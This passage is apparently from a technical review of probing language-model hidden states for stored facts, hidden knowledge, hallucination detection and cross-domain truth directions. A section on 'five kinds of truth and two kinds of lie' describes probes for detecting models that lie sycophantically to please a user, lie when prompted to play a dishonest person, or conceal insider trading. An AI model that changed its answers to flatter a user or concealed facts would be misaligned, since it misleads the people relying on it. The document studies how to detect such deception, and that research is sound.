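The researchers scored the regression and the model's written answers by rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put all counties in the right order and 0 if the order is unrelated to the true one. For common statistics such as population and unemployment, the written answers did at least as well as the regression. The regression did much better on obscure ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. Across the county and firm variables, its correlation averaged 0.16 higher than that of the written answers for both the 8-billion- and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

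The two methods also made different kinds of errors. The model wrote the exact population for many large counties, but for the other variables it kept returning the same few numbers. The regression's estimates were spread out like the real figures but didn't match them exactly. This suggests that the model recalls populations, which appear in many texts, while the regression estimates the rarer figures from whatever else the hidden state encodes about a county, perhaps its income, region and density. Such estimates can fill gaps in a table, but they can't replace looking up a particular number.

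The regression had one advantage in this comparison, because it was trained on many labelled counties and the written answers used none. Buckmann and colleagues also tried prompts with worked examples, but on average these gave less accurate answers than the unfinished sentence. They then tested QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It did better than the direct answers of the model it was built from, but worse than a regression on that model's hidden states.

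The hidden states also depended on what the prompt asked for. When the prompt contained only the name of the region or firm, the regression did worse on all the regional datasets but about as well on firms. For regions, running the model once per variable therefore gives better estimates than reusing one hidden state for every variable.

Whether a probe can read a stored fact also depends on how the model learned it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Models trained on only one wording of each biography memorised the text but could not answer questions about it, even after further training on question answering. When the training text repeated the facts in varied wording and order, the models could answer, and probes could read a person's attributes from the hidden state at the name. Without that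 variety, the information was spread over other tokens of the memorised text. Large models learn from far messier data, but the result suggests that a fact that appears only once in a corpus may be stored where a probe on the name cannot read it, however many labels are used to train the probe.

### Right answers that the model never writes

A model may also recognise a right answer that it would not produce. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge to cover both abilities. A scoring method compares every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one, and the model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. K is much like an AUROC computed within a single question.

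K depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to output tokens, while internal methods can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

The paper tested three external methods of scoring an answer: the probability that the model writes it, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls it correct when shown it. These methods can disagree, as they did for Gemma 2 9B on the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. There were two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

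| Scoring method | Top-ranked answer | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Model's verdict on the answer | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Linear probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The probe gave the two correct answers scores of 0.465 and 0.080. A detector with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected both, so a perfect K does not mean the probe can classify an answer in isolation.

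The full study used about 1,700 test questions on four relations: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. The researchers chose these because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and had another language model compare each answer with Wikidata's. For 64% of the questions, Wikidata's answer was not among the samples, so they added it.

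They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, 500 per relation, and used about 200 more to choose the layer. Each training question supplied one right and one wrong answer, and they kept only questions that the model normally answered correctly. Most of a model's wrong answers are to questions it cannot answer, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers to different questions might learn to recognize hard questions. When both answers are to the same question, the probe has to tell the answers themselves apart. Training on half as many questions gave nearly the same performance.

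The probe achieved a higher K than all three external methods for every model and every relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method in relative terms (a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would be 40%). The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external method was always asking the model to judge a proposed answer. The models were therefore better at recognising right answers than at writing them, and the probe on their hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones better still.

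The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external methods were trained on none. Under the definition, the probe must beat *every* external method, and a classifier trained on the output probabilities might do better than the three methods that Gekhman and colleagues tried. Part of the gap may therefore come from training on the task rather than from extra information in the hidden states.

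In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the correct answer was added to the samples, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those where every sample had failed. A stricter count, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%, found such cases in 7.2% of questions.

Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the paper's totals for the questions about spouses imply more than 200 different answers per question, and a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. A difference in style is harder to rule out. The correct answers in the training set all matched Wikidata's wording, as did the answers that the researchers added, while the wrong answers were whatever the model generated. A probe that had learned to give higher scores to names written in Wikidata's style would favour the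 added answer even without any information about the fact. Adding *wrong* names from Wikidata to the list would test this.

Hidden knowledge of this kind is also hard to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's default answer and 22.0% for the most frequent answer. The probe would have reached 32.0% if Wikidata's answer had always been among the candidates, but adding it requires already knowing the answer. The method is more promising where a complete list of candidates exists, such as a catalogue of record labels, because the probe then only has to pick the right entry.

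### Detecting missing knowledge before the answer

Predicting whether a model knows the answer at all, from its hidden state at the end of the question, takes much less compute than ranking hundreds of answers. The entity latents in Gemma 2 do something similar for whole names, but Aijaz and colleagues made this prediction for single facts. Their questions, in Arabic and English, came from Arabic Wikipedia articles on Arab culture, a subject open models know little about. For each of three models, they fitted a linear probe to 5,000 facts, half known and half unknown.

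| Model | AUROC for known against unknown |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.923 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.890 |

The scores fall as the models get larger, and Aijaz and colleagues suggest that a larger model's knowledge may be harder to read linearly from a single state. The drop could also come from the labels. Gemma 4 31B knew 12.9% of the Arabic facts and the 12B model knew 6.5%, so the larger model's "known" group probably contains more obscure facts, which are more like the unknown ones. Comparing the models on the same facts would help distinguish the two explanations.

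These AUROCs come from balanced samples, but in the full collection 67–93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. At 93%, a model knows 70 of every 1,000 facts. Suppose a probe classifies 88% of each group correctly, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.95 implies if the scores are normally distributed. It then labels about 62 known and 112 unknown facts as "known", so nearly two-thirds of its "known" labels are wrong, while 99% of its "unknown" labels are right. Such a probe can be used to decide when a system should look something up, but is much less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

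Aijaz and colleagues also found that sampling one answer per question is a low-compute alternative for mapping what a model doesn't know. When the sampled answer was wrong, the fact was truly unknown to the model in 91–97% of cases. This test requires the correct answer, whereas a trained probe needs only the question, so the test is useful for producing training labels but not for checking new facts.

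Some of those labels can come from another model. When one model did not know a fact, a model from a different family did not know it either in 76–99% of cases, 4–22 percentage points better than assuming that the second model knew nothing. Known facts overlapped far less. A team switching models could therefore reuse many of its "unknown" labels but would have to collect most of the "known" ones again.

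The paper also argues that the unknown facts are missing from the models. For 91–98% of them, the right answer did not appear in any of eight samples, and the probe classified the facts as unknown. This conflicts with the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who found that a probe could pick out some right answers that were absent from 1,000 samples. Eight samples cannot rule out such cases, and neither can the probe, because it reads the state before any answer appears, and a model that cannot produce a name may still distinguish it from wrong ones. Adding the right answer to a list of wrong ones and testing whether a probe picks it out, as Gekhman and colleagues did, would show how many of the Arabic facts are absent. The share might be high, since the subjects are obscure.

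### Benchmarks for longer answers

An answer of several paragraphs can contain dozens of facts, and a single label for the whole answer does not show which of them are wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled individual names, dates and citations, using a language model with web search to check each one. On Llama 3.3 70B, their best classifiers reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Automatic checking makes it practical to label many facts, but only those that a web search can settle.

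Most studies instead use public benchmarks with one label per answer. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that high scores on several popular benchmarks reflect how the benchmarks were built. They ran 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of those methods on two of the datasets with 11 other models.

Four of the datasets contain right and wrong answers written in advance, which the paper includes in the prompt. The paper describes the answers in the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as written freely by models and then labelled by people or software. The table shows the AUROC of two supervised probes and five methods that need no labels. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's method, here with logistic regression instead of a small neural network. DRIFT, the paper's own probe, uses the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. The text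 comparison measures only how many words the hallucinated answer and the reference answer share, without using the model.

| Dataset | Answers | Text comparison | SAPLMA | DRIFT | Five label-free methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | prewritten | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43–0.50 |
| MedHallu | prewritten | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48–0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | prewritten | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.43–0.59 |
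| Legal questions | prewritten | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48–0.55 |
| RAGTruth | model-written | none | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50–0.54 |
| HaluBench | model-written | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.31–0.67 |

On HaluEval, the text comparison scored 0.98 without access to hidden states. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a probe with a similar score may be detecting differences in wording. When they repeated the test with answers the model generated freely, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

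The second result is better evidence than the first. The formula for the text comparison uses both the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, but a detector checking a new claim has no reference answer. The score of 0.98 therefore does not show that a hallucinated answer can be recognized from its wording alone. SAPLMA's score of only 0.54 also suggests that the text contains no almost perfect clue, because a supervised probe should have found one. The drop to 0.62 does show that prewritten answers are easier for DRIFT. Wording may be one reason, and another may be that a model's own mistakes are more plausible than falsehoods written for a benchmark. Servedio and colleagues saw a similar drop when they moved from template statements to the models' own answers.

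Scores on the same benchmark can also vary widely between papers. In their study of the mean shift, Lee and colleagues fitted logistic regression to the state at the last token, much as SAPLMA does, and reached about 0.96 on the dialogue part of HaluEval and 0.94 on TruthfulQA. PARALLAX reports 0.54 and 0.75. PARALLAX used 500 examples from HaluEval, while Lee and colleagues had 20,000. For TruthfulQA, they had 4,135 answers to about 800 questions. If answers to the same question were in both the training and the test data, their probe could have learned about particular questions, which would inflate the score.

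On HaluBench, the supervised probes did much better than the label-free methods. This is PARALLAX's most reliable result, because it held for all 12 models. SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.879, compared with 0.557 for SelfCheckGPT, which samples ten more answers and looks for contradictions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe most label-free methods as near chance, which slightly understates the two that scored 0.67. The text comparison scored 0.77 on this dataset, so HaluBench also has clues in its wording, and part of the probes' success may come from them.

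RAGTruth gave the worst results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on this dataset, which would leave detection from hidden states unsolved there. But their results include scores outside that range, with 0.78 for a probe on how much hidden states vary between repeated answers and 0.39 for another supervised method. Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent, such as DRIFT's score on MedHallu, which is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in an appendix.

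The RAGTruth sample was also small. The stated split of 500 responses leaves 400 for training and 100 for testing, and about 31 of the test responses are in the smaller class. At that size, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06. A method with a true AUROC of 0.6 could easily score 0.5, so we can't tell from these results whether a detector is useless or just weak.

### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

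*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports much better results on the same benchmark, RAGTruth, with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 for simple linear probes. RAGTruth contains summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data that six language models wrote from supplied source material. Human annotators marked the parts that the source did not support, so even a correct statement counts as an error if the source does not contain it.

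Rathmayr and colleagues probed a separate model, which they call the observer, rather than the models that had written the responses. They gave the observer the source, the question and the finished response, and averaged its hidden states over the response tokens. They then projected these averages onto their 512 main directions of variation and fitted a logistic regression. The four observers were Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

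*Grounding Probes* differs from PARALLAX most obviously in the amount of data. It used 15,090 labelled responses for training, about 38 times as many as PARALLAX, and 2,700 for testing. A preliminary cross-validated test on 5,000 responses gave an AUROC of only 0.73–0.80. The preliminary and final tests differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that this task needs many examples.

The risk of overfitting is high when training examples are scarce. With the full hidden state and a standard penalty, the probe on the 14-billion-parameter observer ranked its training examples almost perfectly, at 0.9995, but scored only 0.801 on the test set. Reducing the state to 512 directions raised the test score to 0.894, and tuning the penalty on the full state worked about as well. DRIFT had 49,164 inputs and only 400 training examples, so its risk of overfitting was much higher.

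Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because 400 examples were enough to reach 0.91 on HaluBench. The origin of the responses may also matter. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as a test in which the model responds freely, but the human labels belong to text by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models, not Llama 3.3 70B. *PARALLAX* does not make clear whether Llama 3.3 70B read these stored responses or wrote new ones. If it read them, it was an observer, like the models in *Grounding Probes*. If it wrote new ones, the old labels would not fit them, and scores near chance would be unsurprising.

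A third set of results also suggests that the problem is the set-up, not the benchmark. Rathmayr and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAPLMA scored 0.803 on RAGTruth responses from Llama models, compared with 0.46 in PARALLAX. Probes can therefore probably work on RAGTruth, but nobody has yet run both protocols on identical data to find the cause of the gap.

The headline AUROC of 0.894 somewhat overstates the probe's performance. GPT-4 made unsupported claims in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral 7B in 55.8%, so in a mixed test set a probe can score higher by recognising the style of a weak model rather than detecting unsupported claims. The AUROC averaged 0.857 when measured separately for each of the six models, and 0.859 when measured separately for each of the three types of task. Longer responses also contain more errors, and length alone reached an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing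 only responses of similar length lowered the probe's score just slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

The choice of token mattered more than the choice of observer. At every layer Rathmayr and colleagues tried, averaging over the response scored at least 0.07 higher than reading a single token. The state at the end of the prompt scored only about 0.52. Aijaz and colleagues obtained their high scores from that same position, but they were predicting whether a model knows a fact, which is largely settled before it answers. Rathmayr and colleagues were predicting whether a summary stays within its source, and that depends on what the summary says.

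### Probes that read another model's text

An observer needs only the text, so it can check models whose hidden states are private. Rathmayr and colleagues tested whether the probe must be trained on labelled responses from the model it will check. They left one of the six models out of the training data and tested the probe on that model's responses. In their strictest test, which also kept the evaluation prompts out of training, the AUROC fell by 0.003 on average. Given the variation between models, they estimated that leaving one out lowers the AUROC by no more than about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so the result is less certain to hold for the subtler errors of current models.

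Probing hidden states also gave much better results than asking the observer models directly whether any part of the response lacked support. The same models scored between 0.418 and 0.728 on the direct question. This gap probably overstates the advantage of hidden states, because the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while the question was a single untuned prompt without examples. One score was below 0.5, which suggests that the prompt suited some models badly.

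A text classifier trained on the same labels is a fairer comparison. LettuceDetect, a model with 396 million parameters that marks unsupported passages, reached an AUROC of 0.864, 0.03 below the best probe. At the standard cut-off it was the better detector, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 0.792 against the probe's 0.763. Averaging the two methods' scores raised the AUROC to 0.924, so each method catches errors that the other misses. Most of what the probe achieves on this task is therefore also possible without hidden states.

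In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) found that a probe on another model's hidden states was slightly better than a probe on Mistral 7B's own states at finding the exact token where an unsupported passage begins in Mistral's RAGTruth responses. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events better than AUROC. Guessing would score 0.005. The best probe on Mistral's states scored 0.221, and the best one on the states of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that only read the text, scored 0.242. If a model held private information about its own mistakes, a probe on its own states should do better than one on an observer's.

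The difference is too small to show that other models' states are better. The test set contained only 57 such tokens, the researchers ran each classifier once, and Mistral's own states did better with two of the five classifiers. All five were neural networks rather than linear probes, so the result may not carry over to simpler tools. Still, it gives no sign that Mistral's states contain a large signal about these errors that other models' states lack.

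On RAGTruth, an observer model can compare the claims with the source text, but without a source it must have learned the facts itself. Gupta and Buscaldi also tested answers that SmolLM2 had written without a source text. The states of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.471 on the same measure, and SmolLM2's own states scored 0.362. However, Gemma 2 is the more capable model and may have learned more of the answers. A small model that has never encountered a record label cannot be expected to detect that a larger one has named the wrong label, but the larger model's own states might still show that the answer was a guess. For facts recalled from memory, access to the model that wrote the answer may therefore matter more when no stronger observer is available.

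Probes on an observer also need suitable labels. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on question-answer pairs without source texts, labelled by whether the answer was correct. They used 428,619 pairs for the Qwen observers and 100,000 for Llama. On RAGTruth, these probes scored 0.642–0.723, while probes trained on 15,090 matching examples scored 0.879–0.894. The two groups also differed in layer, numerical precision and overfitting control. After correcting for overfitting control, the probes trained on matching examples still scored 0.08 to 0.21 higher, with at most a sixth as many examples.

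## Transfer experiments between domains

Rathmayr and colleagues' probes did worse when their training labels came from a different kind of example than the test examples. Transfer experiments measure this loss systematically. Researchers collect labelled examples from several domains, fit a probe on domain A, test it on domain B without refitting, and repeat this for every pair. The scores form a square table, with in-domain results on the diagonal and transfer results off it. With seven domains, the table has 7 in-domain scores and 42 transfer scores.

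A transfer score means little without a comparison. An AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, but it is disappointing if a probe trained on the target domain reaches 0.95, and the transferred probe has no practical use if a method that needs no labels also reaches 0.75.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these tables. If a model had a single truth direction, labels for easy facts, such as which country a city is in, would be enough to check medical answers or summaries, whereas a separate direction for each task would mean that every new use needed new labels.

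### Evidence for task-specific directions

Orgad and colleagues tested transfer between ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. They read the hidden state at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct, most transfer scores were above 0.5. Taken alone, these scores suggest a shared direction.

They then subtracted the score of a simpler method that needs no training and takes the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. A logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability. Within a dataset, the probes beat this method by 0.10 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by 0.21 on mathematics. Across datasets, they rarely beat it. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning.

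Orgad and colleagues made two choices that favoured transfer, which makes its failure more convincing. They used the token and layer that worked best on the target dataset, and they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case a direction had merely flipped. The subtraction shows that a transferred probe is seldom worth using in place of the logits, but the probe may still use different information, since two detectors can have equal scores and make different mistakes.

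Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern with seven datasets. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not between these sets and questions about biology or mathematics. They also compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, and pairs with a higher cosine similarity tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59).

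Azizian and colleagues call these directions near-orthogonal, but that term is too strong for the higher cosines. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower cosines across five models and three question sets. No pair of correctness directions exceeded 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

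Two other pieces of geometric evidence against a shared truth direction are weak. Azizian and colleagues fitted sparse probes, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that most pairs of probes had less than 15% overlap in the hidden-state entries they used. But when several entries carry the same information, this penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily, so two probes could read the same feature from different entries. Azizian and colleagues also plotted the hidden states and saw clusters for each task, with right and wrong answers mixed inside them. This is compatible with a shared truth direction, because the clusters can be in different places while the direction from wrong to right answers stays the same.

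### Training on dozens of datasets

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) started with a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, but only 54% of answers from eight other datasets. They suspected that it had learned quirks of TruthfulQA, and that training on more varied data would prevent this.

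They collected 49 datasets, grouped them into 17 tasks, and trained probes on 14 of the tasks (41 datasets). They tested on the other three: answering short questions, summarising and completing sentences. The table gives accuracies for Llama 2 7B Chat. In the first column, the model itself judged whether each answer was correct. The second column is for a logistic regression probe trained without any data from the test task, and the third is for one trained on data from every dataset, including the one tested.

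| Test dataset | Asking the model | Probe, other tasks only | Probe, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| TriviaQA | 69.9% | 71.4% | 74.5% |
| SciQ | 81.7% | 76.9% | 82.8% |
| XSum | 67.0% | 64.0% | 90.2% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 66.0% | 80.7% | 95.9% |
| Story Cloze | 65.7% | 70.7% | 73.0% |
| HellaSwag | 56.5% | 64.4% | 73.8% |
| COPA | 54.5% | 62.0% | 75.0% |
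| Average | 64.8% | 69.2% | 79.1% |

Accuracy on unseen tasks was 69%, much better than 54%, and it generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks. The variety of the data mattered more than its volume. They take this as a positive sign that a universal hyperplane exists, that is, a flat boundary between "true" and "false" at right angles to the truth direction. A difference-of-means probe did better still on the Mistral 7B base model, reaching 77%.

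The average gain over asking the model was only about four points, though, and training on labels from the target dataset added another ten. Most of that further gain came from a few datasets. The labels added 26 points on XSum and 15 on CNN/Daily Mail, the two sets of news summaries, but only about 3 on the two sets of factual questions. GPT-4 wrote the false versions for many of the text-generation datasets, so a probe trained on labels from the target dataset may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. If so, the table overstates how much those labels help with summaries.

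The probe in this study also differs from a single truth direction because its input concatenates the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers. Liu and colleagues chose the heads by their accuracy on the training tasks. Probes on the residual stream did at least three points worse.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports more optimistic results. Probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B with simple statements about six topics transferred to exam questions, trivia, questions about a supplied passage and summaries. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, although probes usually do better on the dataset they were trained on. This may be because the model has information about whether the simple statements are true but has none about the answers to many of the harder MMLU questions, so the labels for those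 questions only add noise to the training data.

The paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer when it tests changes such as joining two statements with "or". This is a low bar for a practical detector. A test on TriviaQA better shows how useful the probes are. In that test, 55% of the model's sampled answers were right. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right, so it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. Trivia questions require similar skills to the training statements, so this success doesn't conflict with the skill-specific pattern that Orgad and colleagues found.

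### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are partly right. According to their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, hidden states contain some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in only one, and many in between. A probe fitted on a single domain learns a mixture of these directions.

They tested the idea on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of truth:

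| Type | Example of a true or acceptable statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated about 1,200 statements for each type except the ethical one, which uses 4,000 examples adapted from an existing dataset.

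Two further datasets concern lying. For the one on sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, such as the integral of x², and recorded its answer, say A. They then asked again as a user who claimed a relevant doctorate and preferred answer D. If the model switched to D, they labelled the reply a lie. In the matching honest case, the user preferred A and the model answered A. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot separate them by detecting agreement.

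In the other dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. Ying and colleagues reversed the labels here, counting a true statement as the lie because the user expects falsehoods.

In-domain AUROC was above 0.95 in every case. Probes fitted on any of the five types of statement also worked on the other four. For example, a probe fitted on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. These probes failed on the two lying datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A probe for sycophantic lying scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and one fitted after the dishonest prompt scored about 0.28 on the five types. Results on three older tests of deceptive behaviour were mixed but mostly good.

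Because the labels are reversed, a probe that still tracked literal truth after the dishonest prompt would score near 0 on that dataset, and one that tracked whether the model met the user's expectation would score near 1. The score of about 0.55 fits neither pattern. The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe partly tracks literal truth, so some of the failure comes from how a lie is defined rather than from the model.

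Ying and colleagues then fitted one probe on all the domains together. It did about as well on each domain, including the two lying datasets, as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that domain-general directions exist and that training on one domain had failed to find them.

### What joint training can and cannot establish

A general truth direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer between domains. Suppose hidden states have three entries. The first tracks truth in every domain, averaging +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second tracks truth only in domain A, and the third only in domain B, each with averages of +3 and −3. In domain C, only the first entry tracks truth. Each entry has normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The table gives the AUROC of two difference-of-means probes and of the general direction.

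| Direction | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on A: (1, 3, 0) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fitted on A and B: (1, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| General: (1, 0, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe fitted on A does badly on B even though the general direction would score 0.92 there, so poor transfer does not prove that the model lacks a general direction. But someone with labels from A alone cannot find that direction, however many labels they have, because A's own cue is stronger and nothing in the labels favors the general direction over it.

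Joint training solves the problem for B only because it uses labels from B. It also doesn't prove that a general direction exists, since the joint probe gets most of its score by adding the separate cues and would still score 1.00 on A and B if the first entry were pure noise. Azizian and colleagues observed something similar when a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes, and about as well as a probe made by adding the seven separate weight vectors. They read this as support for separate directions, while Ying and colleagues read a very similar result as support for general ones. The good transfer among the five types of truth is better evidence of something shared, because those probes succeeded on domains from which they had no labels.

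The last column of the table is the relevant one for someone with a new domain, because it shows results when the test domain is missing from the training data. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially for every task. Sixteen small neural networks, with a further component to choose between them, did no better than a linear probe. They then used labels from the seventh task, but only to find the best weighted sum of the directions learned from the other six. This sum also performed worse than a probe trained on the seventh task without that restriction. Liu and colleagues had more success on unseen tasks, perhaps because they trained on 41 datasets instead of six.

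Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, ran the same kind of test on Gemma 3 12B with datasets of trivia, medical exam questions and mathematics problems, training on two and testing on the third. PEP adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input and trains them together with the probe, while the model's weights stay fixed.

| Dataset left out | Linear probe | PEP |
|---|---|---|
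| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

Most of these scores are close to guessing, although each pair of datasets provided more than 14,000 training examples. The in-domain scores come from other models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Linear probes on Qwen3 8B, for example, reached 0.70–0.78 in-domain on the same datasets. PEP improved nearly all the in-domain scores, but on unseen datasets it clearly helped only with trivia and did worse than the linear probe on mathematics.

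If a probe's direction ranks answers badly, a more cautious cut-off cannot correct the ranking. Azizian and colleagues tried to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default cut-off, their probes accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers and 52% of right ones. A method designed for new tasks accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of right ones.

### A better measure of the angle between two probes

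Plain cosine similarity treats all entries of a hidden state alike, but most of the variation in Ying and colleagues' data lay along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without this affecting their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

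Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 4 and 0.01, and the probes are (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their plain cosine is (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, which makes them look nearly opposite. Their cosine weighted by variance is (4 − 0.25)/(4 + 0.25), or 0.88. The second entry hardly varies, so the probes rank most statements in much the same way.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted the transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine's R² was always above 0.95, while the plain cosine's ranged from 0.01 to 0.55. These results weaken the argument from low cosines in Azizian and colleagues and in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, since both used the plain cosine. They don't affect Azizian and colleagues' poor transfer scores, which don't depend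 on either cosine.

The close fit is expected because the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect on domain B and probe A gives almost the same scores there, probe A must do well too. The formula requires probe B, and fitting probe B requires labels from domain B. The formula can therefore explain why a transfer failed, but a team without labels can't use it to predict whether an existing probe will work in a new domain.

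### Chat training, erasure and steering

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models to find out where the gap between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods comes from. Probes fitted on factual types of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. The researchers suggest that chat training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood inside the model, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

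The evidence for that explanation is a correlation across a few pairs of models. In the Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so it depends partly on how one fits the probe. Even at 0.74, a detector of sycophantic lying would need its own labels.

To find both general and domain-specific directions, researchers fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, fitted another, and repeated this. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which the model conceals insider trading. After removing several shared directions, the researchers fitted probes on single domains. Most of these worked well in their own domain but performed near chance elsewhere.

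A direction that works in only one dataset may reflect cues specific to the topic, as Bürger and colleagues' results on cities suggested, rather than a special kind of truth. It may also reflect Gemini's way of writing false statements.

Ying and colleagues ran a second erasure experiment to look for directions between the domain-specific and the general. When they removed everything that linearly predicted one type of truth, probes for the remaining types still worked in their own domains but no longer transferred to some of the others. In a simple model of these results, most of the information lies in directions shared by three to six domains, rather than being spread smoothly along a scale from specific to general.

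Ying and colleagues also steered Llama 8B with these directions. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. They added a direction at layer 15 and measured the change in the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Domain-specific directions raised the log ratio by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

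These effects are small, making the correct answer about 5% more likely or 7% less likely relative to the wrong one, and they were largest where the model already strongly preferred the correct answer. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, so the general direction may have failed on factual questions because it came partly from the sycophancy data. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, useful for monitoring a model but not part of how the model produces answers.

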